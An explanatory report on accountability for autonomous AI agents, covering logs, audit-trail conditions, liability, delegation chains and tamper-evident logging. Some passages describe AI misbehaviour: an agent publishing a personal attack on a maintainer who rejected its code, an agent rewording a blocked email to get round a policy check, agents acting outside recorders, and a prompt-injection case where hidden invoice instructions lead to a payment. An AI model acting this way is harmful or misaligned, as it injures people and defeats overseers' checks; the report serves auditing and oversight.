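# Accountability assurances for autonomous AI agents: logs, audit trails and statements of liability

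## What is an accountability assurance, and how is it meant to earn trust?

An accountability assurance is something a company offers to show that outsiders can trace what its AI agent did and that someone will take responsibility for the result. The usual forms are logs of the agent's actions, audit trails that tie those actions to people, and statements of who will pay for harm. Autonomous agents pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. They may delete files, send messages or make payments before anybody has looked at their work, so people who depend on them want to know what recourse they have if something goes wrong.

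*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed private information. Nian and colleagues argue that with most agents now in use, nobody can say with confidence what the system did, whether it followed the company's policy, or who was responsible.

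Whether people can reconstruct an agent's act, whether somebody must answer for it and whether the agent was reliable are separate questions. The company might establish exactly which record the agent opened and which employee gave it the task but owe the affected customer nothing, or it might pay the customer at once without knowing how the leak happened. Neither the reconstruction nor the payment would show whether the agent sent one bad email in a million or one in fifty.

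### Logs, audit trails and liability statements

A log is an automatic, time-ordered record of events in a system. For the email, it might consist of four timestamped entries: records opened, outside service called, draft written, message sent. An audit trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct an action and who authorised it. For the email, it would have to connect the sent message to the employee's request and to the permission under which the agent opened the records. Nian and colleagues list five conditions that a record must meet before an audit can reach a defensible verdict. They trace responsibility along a chain from the user to the agent, then to a "skill" (an add-on, often from a third party), a tool and an outside service. If the log captures only the last step, an investigator can see which component acted but not who initiated the action.

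Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and a liability statement is a declaration by which a party accepts, limits, refuses or transfers that duty. At least two companies could issue one about the email: the provider, which developed the AI system or put it on the market, and the deployer, which put it to use. The deployer might promise to compensate its customers for any loss the agent causes, while the provider's terms might make the deployer carry all the risk. Those terms may determine whether the deployer can afford to keep its promise.

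### What counts as an assurance

The term has roots in two older fields. Research on how people supervise automatic machinery studied the displays that inform the operator, and research on why people buy from websites studied the "trust cues" on a seller's pages. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* drew the two together and defined an assurance as a property or behaviour of an artificially intelligent agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. In Israelsen's example, an unmanned vehicle must escape a pursuer through a road network, watched by an operator who knows little about how it makes decisions. If the vehicle reports a poor chance of escape and the operator trusts its plan less as a result, the assurance has worked.

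The survey's title comes from HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, trying to calm an astronaut after killing his crewmates. HAL's words fit the definition, which doesn't require an assurance to be true or the resulting trust to be deserved. Israelsen therefore advises designers to aim for appropriate use, by steering people away from both relying too much on a system and neglecting one that would have served them.

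A log counts as an assurance under this definition. A later version of the survey, *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2017), arranges assurances along a spectrum from "integral" ones, which affect how the agent performs its core task, to "supplemental" ones, which have no direct effect on performance. A log that a company keeps for later inspection belongs at the supplemental end, because the agent would have sent the same email if logging had been switched off.

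A company's promise to pay does not fit Israelsen's definition of an assurance, because Israelsen holds that every assurance comes from some capability of the agent. But such a promise can also change how far a customer is willing to rely on the system. The definition therefore needs to be widened to cover any property or behaviour of an agent, or promise about it, that affects how far people trust the agent.

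### Accountability as a relation

Accountability is an older term, and a vaguer one. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007), a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrow definition that researchers on AI have since adopted. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

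Scholars disagreed about the last element. Some thought reporting, justifying and debating were enough. Bovens included the possibility of sanctions because without it an actor merely volunteers information. But he preferred the milder word "consequences" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still obtains redress, and bad publicity can ruin a career without any formal penalty.

Applied to the email, the definition separates the work of a log from the work of a liability statement:

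| Part of the relation | In the email case | What a log contributes | What a liability statement contributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | The deployer, perhaps also the provider | A link from the email to whoever ran the agent | A party that accepts or refuses the role |
| Forum | The customer, a regulator, a court | Nothing, unless the forum can read it | Little |
| Explanation | How private data came to be in the message | Evidence of the sequence of events | Nothing |
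| Judgement | Whether the company broke the law or its own policy | Facts to check against the rule | Nothing, though a promise to pay regardless of fault makes the question less pressing |
| Consequences | Compensation, a fine, lost business | Nothing by itself | A duty to pay, or an attempt to escape one |

Publishing the whole log would not by itself create accountability. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition, since open information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view about legal remedies. They compare four bases for holding agents to account: letting people observe the agent, giving it a public reputation, blocking harmful actions in advance, and tracing an action to a definite legal person. They argue that only tracing gives an injured party a remedy, because one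 can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail "and still have no defendant".

He and colleagues have a stake in this conclusion, because they helped build the system they describe, a Chinese national identity system for tracing agents. But a case in *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) supports them. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, published a personal attack on a maintainer of a popular software library who had rejected its contribution. The attack was public, but for over a week nobody could identify the agent's operator, and OpenClaw's licence disclaimed liability. He and colleagues concede that tracing also has a limit, because the person it identifies may be a stand-in for the one who is really responsible.

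Nian and colleagues use a less demanding notion of accountability than Bovens does. They consider it achievable once an auditor can determine from the record whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible for any violation. That is enough for a judgement, but Bovens's definition also requires a forum that can impose consequences. An investigator could identify the employee, the skill and the service behind the leaked email, but on Bovens's definition no one would be accountable to the customer unless a forum could attach a consequence to that finding. Kun (2025) agrees with Bovens in *Can AI be Accountable?*, arguing that accountability cannot exist without sanctions.

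An AI agent might plausibly come to fill one part of the actor's role, which is explaining its conduct. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) explores software that would give accounts of its own conduct and demand accounts from others. It is harder to see how an agent could face consequences. Nguyen and colleagues drew on interviews with 27 AI professionals, one of whom compared an agent to a dog that bites, where the victim sues the owner. They conclude that AI systems lack the capacities that punishment presupposes and that better engineering will not supply them. Even if that prediction proves wrong, an agent today has no legal personality, so a customer cannot sue it.

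Bovens's work on large organisations suggests a way round the difficulty. When many people contribute to a bad outcome, courts and regulators often hold the organisation accountable as a single actor, without first working out which official did what. Under the same approach, the company that deployed the email agent would answer for the leak, whichever component failed.

### Structural assurance, trust and trustworthiness

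Online shopping posed an earlier version of the customer's problem. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) observe in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* that buyers cannot judge a seller from a web page as they could face to face. McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar (2000), in *Trust in E-Commerce Vendors*, cite a survey in which almost 95% of consumers had at some time refused to give personal information to a website, and 63% of those gave distrust as the reason. Sellers tried several remedies. Amazon, for example, offered to cover any losses from credit card fraud, which was in effect a statement of liability. Buyers who believed the offer did not have to judge Amazon's computer security.

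McKnight and Chervany (2000), in *What is Trust?*, call what that buyer had "structural assurance". They compared 65 published definitions of trust and separated beliefs about a particular person from beliefs about the setting in which people deal with one another. Structural assurance is a belief about the setting, namely that things will probably go well because guarantees, contracts, regulations or legal remedies are in place. The idea owes much to the sociologist Lynne Zucker's history of how licensing, auditing and law enforcement allowed Americans to trust strangers. In McKnight and Chervany's summary, such institutions made sure that the other person was "either afraid to harm you or punished" for doing it.

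McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) applied the concept of structural assurance to machines in *Trust in Technology*, specifying that the belief holds "regardless of the characteristics of the specific technology". Structural assurance is therefore useful to a customer who cannot inspect an agent, but it gives them little information about the agent. Someone who believes that the law will protect them may rely on an email system without knowing its error rate, and may keep relying on it after the error rate has doubled.

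Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on something, while trustworthiness is a quality of the thing itself. McKnight and colleagues judge a technology's trustworthiness by whether it has the functions a task needs, offers adequate help, and operates consistently. People can trust a system too much or too little, as when customers embrace an agent that leaks data or shun one that almost never does. Trust that matches how reliable a system is is called calibrated trust.

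People may also trust several things at once. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) sorts the objects of trust into the technology, the organisation behind it and the surrounding structures of law and oversight. A credible promise to pay can make it reasonable to trust the company without giving any more reason to trust its agent.

The customer whose details leaked may never have chosen to deal with an agent. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) argues that the trust of people in that position depends on a system of regulation that visibly works, including documentation that outsiders can audit. On this view, the records a company keeps for its own reviewers are necessary but not enough.

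### Two routes to justified trust

An assurance can give people a good reason to rely on an agent even if it doesn't change how the agent works. One way is through compensation and correction after harm. The customer recovers the loss, and the company changes the agent so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. Kun treats such changes as the final stage of accountability, arguing that its real purpose is to improve future conduct and that reward and punishment are only tools for doing so. Logs and liability statements depend on each other here, because the customer may be unable to show that the agent caused the loss without the log, and nobody has to pay for a proven loss unless someone is liable. The company must also have the money to pay, and some harm can't be repaired, such as when the recipient has already read the email.

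The other route is the incentive to take care beforehand. A company that expects to pay for leaks has a reason to test its agent, limit the records it can open or make an employee approve outgoing messages. Bovens notes that many actors foresee a forum's bad verdict and adjust their policies before it comes. Knowles and colleagues call reliance on laws and sanctions to produce this effect "deterrence-based trust", and they cite research in which people were more trustworthy when they knew they would have to answer for their conduct. That research concerns people, and a threat of liability can make an agent safer only through the staff who build, configure and supervise it.

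Some invented figures show how the routes differ and how they affect each other. Suppose the agent leaks private data in one email per thousand, and each leak costs a customer 2,000 euros. The expected loss is 2 euros an email. If the company guarantees to repay three quarters of any loss, it bears 1.50 euros of that and the customer bears 50 cents, but leaks are as frequent as before. A check that halves the number of leaks would save the company 75 cents an email, so it is worth buying at 40 cents an email. At 90 cents, the company would do better to keep compensating customers, although the check would save customer and company 1 euro between them. The company's incentive also depends on the quality of the log. If poor records mean customers can prove only one leak in three, the company's expected payout drops to 50 cents an email. The 40-cent check would then save it only 25 cents, so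 it has no financial reason to install the check.

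## What must a log contain for someone to reconstruct what an agent did?

The customer in the email case can show how the leak happened only if the company's records contain the evidence. Ordinary software logs are often a poor source, because developers write them to help fix faults and record whatever seemed useful at that point in the code. An audit record has to serve as evidence in a dispute, so it needs a fixed structure and no gaps. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), companies that run agents mostly ignore this difference and treat the audit record as another log stream with a compliance tag.

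Nian and colleagues work out what the evidence must contain by starting from the end of an investigation. They write an auditor's verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding that it complied with a stated policy or violated it, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the protection on the record. Each part of the verdict depends on one of their five conditions.

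| Condition | Part of the verdict | The auditor's question | Main measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | s | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of needed details that survive for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record reveals; amount of activity missing |
| Policy checkability | ν | Can the record settle whether the agent complied? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay before a violation can be determined |
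| Responsibility attribution | r | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | σ | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Strength of protection; time needed to verify it |

### Actions and their context

Action recoverability concerns actions that a policy might cover, such as tool calls, database queries, file operations, approvals and handovers to other agents. It does not require a record of everything that happens inside the model. Suppose the email agent took ten such actions and the log has entries for eight of them. Coverage is then 8/10, or 0.8. Suppose also that an investigator needs five details of each action: the tool, the inputs, the result, the time and who requested it. If the eight entries preserve three of the five on average, fidelity is 3/5, or 0.6.

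Fidelity overstates how complete the log is because it averages over recorded actions only. The investigator needs 50 details and has 8 × 3 = 24 of them, or 48%. Nian and colleagues keep coverage and fidelity separate because they measure different failures. For example, a log could list every database query (coverage of 1) but omit what the agent asked for and what came back (fidelity near 0). An investigator also can't tell from either number which details are missing. A log can score high and still be little help if the missing details include the recipient and text of the leaked email.

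Even a full record of each action can mislead if it leaves out the context. Suppose that, in the email case, a policy check blocks the agent's first message, the agent changes the text, and a human approves the new version. If the log contains only the database query and the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent's first message was acceptable or the agent changed it to get round a block.

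Lifecycle coverage is the share of lifecycle phases that the log shows. Nian and colleagues also measure how much is missing, because a log that shows nine out of ten phases could be missing one step or a thousand. They don't resolve how to tell whether a missing approval phase means that no approval took place or that the recorder missed it. Markers at the start and end of each phase might distinguish the two cases.

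### Why a long log can leave a simple rule undecidable

Policy checkability concerns rules that a machine can test against the record. For each rule, the test can return "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". Suppose a rule requires prior approval for every email, and the company's log accurately records the time, tool, recipient, text and outcome of every action but has no field for approval. If the agent sends 1,000 emails, the log will be the same whether a supervisor approved all of them or none. The test can therefore only return "undecidable", and more entries in the same format would not change that.

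Nian and colleagues prove in general that a rule is undecidable if any field it requires is missing from every log entry that bears on it. They concede that the result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from calling a field "required". But it means that a company must choose its log's fields with its rules in mind before the agent starts work, because no later analysis can restore a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere.

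The approval can be recorded in a separate entry from the email, provided an auditor can link the two. Unlike a missing approval field, an empty one is evidence of a violation if the software reliably fills the field whenever someone approves.

The proof covers only rules about the structure of events. The customer complains that the email disclosed private information, and whether it did depends on what the text means. Nian and colleagues list rules that depend on meaning as an open problem. A company's log could therefore be enough to check all of its structural rules, but someone would still have to read the email to answer the main question, which is possible only if the company kept a copy.

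### Responsibility, integrity and the choice of threshold

Responsibility attribution requires the whole chain from the component that acted back to the person or organisation that started the task. If the email passed through five parties and the log identifies only four, the main measure counts the action as unattributed, although the four still count towards the average length of chain recovered. The other conditions depend on evidence integrity, since an auditor can't rely on an entry that someone may have changed without detection. Nian and colleagues grade integrity on a four-level scale, from unprotected records to digitally signed ones.

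Nian and colleagues call a run of an agent "auditable" when seven of the ten measures in the table of conditions meet thresholds suited to the deployment. The other three (the delay before a violation can be determined, the average length of chain recovered and the time needed to verify the record) describe how good an audit is and how much effort it takes, not whether one is possible. They don't suggest where to set the thresholds, and a company that set them low enough could describe almost any log as auditable, so anyone comparing two companies' claims would need the underlying scores. To encourage disclosure, they propose an "Auditability Card" on which a developer answers one question for each of the five conditions and a sixth about what happens when logs go missing.

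### Two proposed formats

More concrete proposals specify which fields a log should contain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that stores eight kinds of information about each action. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format with twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the time, the type of action and its outcome. The table compares the prototype's eight fields with their nearest equivalents in Sharif's format.

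| Flight Recorder field | What it would hold for the email | Nearest equivalent in Sharif's format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | The tool and inputs that the model proposed | Tool name, with a hash of the inputs |
| Policy evaluation | Which checks ran, their verdicts and the policy version | Outcome such as "denied"; policy reference and reasons optional |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what the screen showed them | Optional field for a human override |
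| Execution | The exact command that ran | Hash of the inputs, and whether the entry came before, during or after the action |
| Effects | Confirmation of sending, or an error | Outcome, with a hash of the tool's response |
| Context provenance | The records the agent had read, and whether it was in a test or live system | Optional hash of the agent's input |
| Code provenance | Versions of the agent, its tools and its skills | Agent version; model and tool versions optional |
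| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the email, and with what authority | Receiving agent, its trust level and a hash of the task |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, but nobody can recover the data from it. To protect privacy, Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, so a company that wants to keep them must store them separately. Without that store, an investigator could confirm that a given text matches the fingerprint but could not learn from the log what the email contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues also keep content out of the main log, but their design includes an encrypted copy of it, and the operator can release the key to a single event. If the operator loses the copies, only proof that an event took place remains. Both designs leave out the model's reasoning, though Sharif's has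 an optional hash of it.

Sharif's format does not fully cover the rule about prior approval. An entry can record that the agent referred the email to a supervisor and name the supervisor, but the format has no set field for the supervisor's answer. The optional override field is for cases where a person steps in to change what the agent would have done. A company that follows the format could therefore show that it had obeyed the rule only if it had added its own approval field.

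Sharif's format is stronger on timing. An entry written after an email has gone out cannot show that any check came first. The August 2026 version therefore requires every entry to state whether it was written before, during or after the action, and a refusal counts only if its entry was written beforehand. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, an action such as sending a message needs two entries, one for the authorisation and one for the result. Sharif added this requirement after outside developers who had built software to the March version pointed out that it was missing.

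The format is not an adopted standard. Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. According to the IETF's listing, the March version had no assigned area director and was not in the publication process. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

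Fixed fields make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and searched for the answers to specific questions. In a plain log, a keyword search for the safety check that had assessed a harmful command returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct. A keyword search for the relevant handover between agents returned 13, again with one correct. Searches on the structured fields returned only the correct entries. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, and a plain log is a weak baseline, so the margin would probably be smaller against a good commercial tool.

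Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their recorder captures every action, because an agent that acts by a route outside the recorder leaves no entry. The coverage figure of 0.8 therefore can't be calculated from the log alone, which contains only eight of the agent's ten actions. Evidence of the other two would have to come from another source, such as the mail server's records.

### How delegation breaks the chain

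Chains of responsibility tend to break where one agent hands work to another. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which calls an outside service through a third-party skill. The log records only B's call, so B appears to have initiated an action that it merely carried out.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains how the information is lost. The coordinating agent summarises the user's request and gives a second agent only part of it. The second agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains hidden instructions to make a payment, and the agent passes these to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had given it permission only to read.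 The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Every identity check succeeds, yet nothing in the service's records connects the payment to what the user asked for. Surapani and colleagues consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate.

The problem is worse when several companies are involved, because each keeps its own log, with its own format and clock, and may verify only its own part of the chain. If one company's agent asks another company's agent to contact a customer, the two companies may later disagree about what the request allowed, and neither has reason to accept the other's records. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the second agent's log entry refer to the matching entry in the first agent's log. For work between companies, they add a signed delegation token, a statement of the authority one party grants another,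 with a digital signature that outsiders can check.

Surapani and colleagues review several schemes of this kind. In one, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, the system records a person's authorisation at the start of a session, and every agent that passes the task on adds a signed entry. In others, each agent can narrow the authority it received but never widen it. Suppose the employee authorises a reply to one customer, and the agent gives a mail skill permission to write to that customer's address. If the skill then writes to someone else, the investigator can see which step exceeded the permission.

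A signature proves that the holder of a key granted some authority, but not that the employee meant the agent to send that particular email. Someone who signs off on "deal with this complaint" approves a goal, and the agents choose the steps. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography cannot close this gap. In their view, either a person must approve the important actions or somebody must formally show that an action falls within the original instruction. They describe the schemes, which also need every agent in the chain to sign, as early proposals.

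### What it costs, and how far current agents fall short

Nian and colleagues used Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, to measure the delay that better records add. Aegis examines each call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, and writes a signed record in each case. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds, excluding time spent waiting for a reviewer. Users would hardly notice this delay, since a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The records also need little storage. Sharif estimates that an agent that logs 10,000 entries a day would fill between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes in a year, without the raw content.

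Aegis saves each call's inputs, output, time and policy decision, but it identifies only the immediate caller, not the full chain behind it. Getting separate agents, tools and companies to pass along who asked for what is therefore a bigger obstacle to good records than speed.

The evidence on how badly current agents do is weaker. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects in which their tool, Agent Audit, reported 617 security findings. It rated 44% of them critical, and 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are only a proxy for poor auditability. They argue that a program with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but an agent's security doesn't determine whether it keeps detailed logs.

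The raw count of findings probably also overstates the number of real flaws. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. In the six-project scan, only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues built all the tools they tested, examined no commercial systems, and have not yet done a complete audit of a working agent.

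One method for investigating when the logs are gone hides a statistical signal in the text that each agent writes, so that someone with the right key can tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test that stripped out every agent identifier, its attribution rate was 22% to 24%, against at most 4% for the alternatives. The method can help identify an author, but it can't show whether anyone approved the message.

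Surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies could not trace their agents' actions. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, reported that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass a compliance audit of their agents' behaviour or access. Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) reports that 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, and that 21% kept a real-time inventory of active agents. Strata commissioned the survey and sells identity software, so it benefits from alarming answers.

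The question behind the 28% figure asked about all environments, so a company that can trace its agents in nine systems out of ten would fall outside the 28%. Surapani and colleagues therefore read too much into the figure when they infer that, if it is representative, about three quarters of deployments lack this kind of accountability.

A separate release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. It appears to draw on the January survey of 228 IT and security professionals described in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* All these figures are respondents' judgements of their own organisations. No one checked which fields the logs held, so the logs could be better or worse than the answers suggest.

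The Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects many agents to their tools and data, is one likely cause of poor records. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that the protocol has no built-in standard for tracing or logging, so each company has to choose which fields to record. Duraphe thinks most companies assume their records are good enough until an incident happens and they have to check them.

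## How can an outsider tell that a log has not been altered?

Even if the company in the email case recorded every field an investigator needs, the customer would still depend on a log that the company wrote, stores and can edit. The company might want to change the log to avoid paying compensation, as might an employee who approved the email without reading it or an intruder who took over the agent.

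Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that whoever keeps the log can't be trusted. They consider it impractical to stop that party from altering or destroying records in its custody, so they aim for a tamper-evident log, which lets outsiders detect later changes.

### Hashes and hash chains

The basic tool is again the hash, or fingerprint, of an entry. SHA-256, the hash function in both the Flight Recorder and Aegis, gives a 32-byte result whatever the length of the input. Changing one character of an entry produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. If the customer had kept the hash of the email's log entry since the day the agent sent the email, they could check that the company later produces the same entry. But if only the company holds the hash, it can edit the entry and calculate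 a new hash to match.

A hash chain lets one fingerprint protect many entries. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

prev(i) = H(entry(i − 1))

where H is the hash function. Take the four entries for the email: records opened, outside service called, draft written, message sent. If someone later changes the first entry to hide which records the agent opened, its hash no longer matches the value stored in the second. Correcting the second entry changes its own hash, which breaks the link to the third, and so on. An outsider who has kept only the hash of the fourth entry can therefore detect a change to any of them. Without that outside copy, a company that controls the whole log can recalculate every link, and the new chain will look as sound as the old one.

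*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes how to protect a chain against an intruder who takes over the machine partway through. The machine starts with a secret key shared with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to authenticate an entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the original. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work backwards to the earlier keys. The intruder can delete old entries but can't forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the gap the next time the machines communicate.

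This method works only if the machine was trustworthy until the break-in. A company that planned to cheat from the start could save a copy of the first key, derive all the later keys from it and rewrite the log at any time.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature lets outsiders check who vouched for a record. The signer calculates it from the record with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify it. Nian and colleagues rank signed records above hash-chained and append-only ones on their integrity scale. Aegis, the program they used to measure delays, reaches the top level because it chains and signs its records.

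However, a company that signs its log with its own private key can rewrite the log and sign it again. It can also keep two signed versions, one for the regulator and another for the customer, each with an unbroken chain. Cryptographers call this a fork, and nobody can detect it by examining either version alone.

Signatures may also have become easier to forge. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to cryptography that resists quantum computers, after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some systems now in use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the list of algorithms in the advisory that signatures based on 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Aegis uses one such scheme, Ed25519. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants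 you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the alternatives on which Valsorda bases this inference. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid but would not name the affected algorithms.

If Valsorda is right, someone with enough resources could sign false log entries in a company's name and give them any date. Hash functions do not rely on elliptic curves, so an outsider who already holds a hash of the log could still use it to detect the forgery. This check is not possible if a signature is the log's only protection.

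### Merkle trees and published roots

To rule out forks, the company has to place a fingerprint of its log somewhere that it cannot change and that everyone can see. Publishing one for every entry would be expensive, so most designs first combine many entries in a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For the email's four entries, with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is

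H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

where ‖ means "joined to". To prove that the fourth entry belongs to the log, the company hands over the entry itself, h₃ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The customer hashes the entry, combines it with the two values and checks that the result equals the published root. They don't need to see the other three entries.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed 3 kilobytes to prove that a given event was present, whereas a plain hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

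The Agent Flight Recorder, the prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, combines chains, trees and publication. It closes a batch after a set number of events, builds a tree with root M(t), and calculates

R(t) = H( M(t) ‖ R(t − 1) )

The value R(t) goes onto a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Each published value includes the one before it, so removing a whole batch leaves a visible break.

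Suppose an agent produces 100,000 events and the recorder closes a batch after every 100. The company then publishes 1,000 roots. A tree of 100 events needs seven levels of pairing, since six cover only 64 events and seven cover up to 128. To prove that one event took place, the company therefore supplies the event's record and seven 32-byte hashes (224 bytes in total). The outsider calculates M(t) from these, joins it to the previous published root, and compares the result with R(t).

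Publishing all 1,000 roots would cost about $2.30 on a "layer 2" network, a cheaper system built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the prices, so the dollar figures will change as market prices do. Larger batches cost less but leave recent entries exposed for longer. At one event a second, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of entries before the next root is published. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds and cost about $23 on the layer 2 network.

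The full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the recorder had to prepare the root for publication. The researchers also edited, deleted, reordered and forked entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The full system detected every change and raised no false alarms. A hash chain alone missed edits and deletions of the last event, because no later event holds its hash. It also missed every fork, which the researchers could detect only by comparing the log with the published roots.

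These workloads were largely synthetic. The only real ones were five recordings of a coding agent, with 38 events in total, which the researchers used to check speed and storage. Perfect detection is also mathematically expected when a verifier has the correct root, so the tampering tests mostly show that the prototype implements the mathematics properly.

### Whom the outsider still has to trust

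A blockchain is one of several places to put the fingerprint.

| Method | Whom the outsider must trust | Agreement needed in advance? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write-once storage | Whoever has custody of the storage | Yes, on the custodian | The custodian may be the company itself |
| Timestamping service | The service | Yes, on the service | A company could obtain timestamps for two versions |
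| Transparency log | The log's operator, with auditors as a check | Yes, on the log | The operator could show people different versions if auditors do not compare them |
| Public blockchain | The network, to stay available and keep its history fixed | No | Fees, outages and the need to know which account is the company's |

Write-once storage is the only method here that physically prevents deletion. Schneier and Kelsey cite writable CDs and paper printouts as examples, and mention that the investigator Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose. But a company could still lose or swap the disc. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders must still trust the operator when an append-only log is kept inside the operator's own systems.

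A timestamping service signs a statement that it received a certain hash at a certain time. A transparency log is a public Merkle tree that its operator may only add to; the best-known one records the certificates that identify websites. Crosby and Wallach designed their tree so that an operator can efficiently prove that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. However, someone has to request that proof, and auditors have to compare the roots they have received. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible, and warn that tampering goes unnoticed in a log that nobody examines.

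Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is worth its cost mainly when the two sides of a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party beforehand. For companies that have agreed on one, a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. They did not test either alternative against their own system.

The customer who received the leaked email never agreed with the company on whose records to trust, so a blockchain would suit that case. But a regulator could achieve much the same by requiring every company to use a particular timestamping service or transparency log. The customer would then rely on an institution that the company did not choose.

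### What an unaltered log leaves open

Financial auditors distinguish between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the record includes every event). Hashes and signatures establish neither. A hash chain stays intact even when an email bypasses the recorder. The Flight Recorder can reveal that a whole batch is missing, but not that someone left an event out of a batch before closing it.

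Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, show how a second record can help an outsider tell whether a log has been altered. In their invented case, a firm states that a person approves every external email. They narrow this to a claim that an auditor can check: during March 2026, a person gave permission, naming the recipient and the file, for every email with an attachment before the agent sent it outside the firm. The agent, the server that grants permissions, and the mail gateway that all external email must pass through each keep a separate log.

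For one email, the agent's log records that a user clicked "confirm" in a chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the permission server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim that every email was permitted, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every delivery at the gateway to a permission. It can't do this for another email, because a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour and the agent's log entry doesn't identify a permission. Zhao and colleagues would call that email undecidable.

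All three logs belong to the same firm, so someone who distrusts the whole firm would want evidence from outside it. In the email case, the recipient's inbox provides some. Other actions, such as reading a customer's file, may leave no record outside the firm. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the recorder inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An auditor could then check that the firm had not modified the recorder, but not whether the agent could bypass it.

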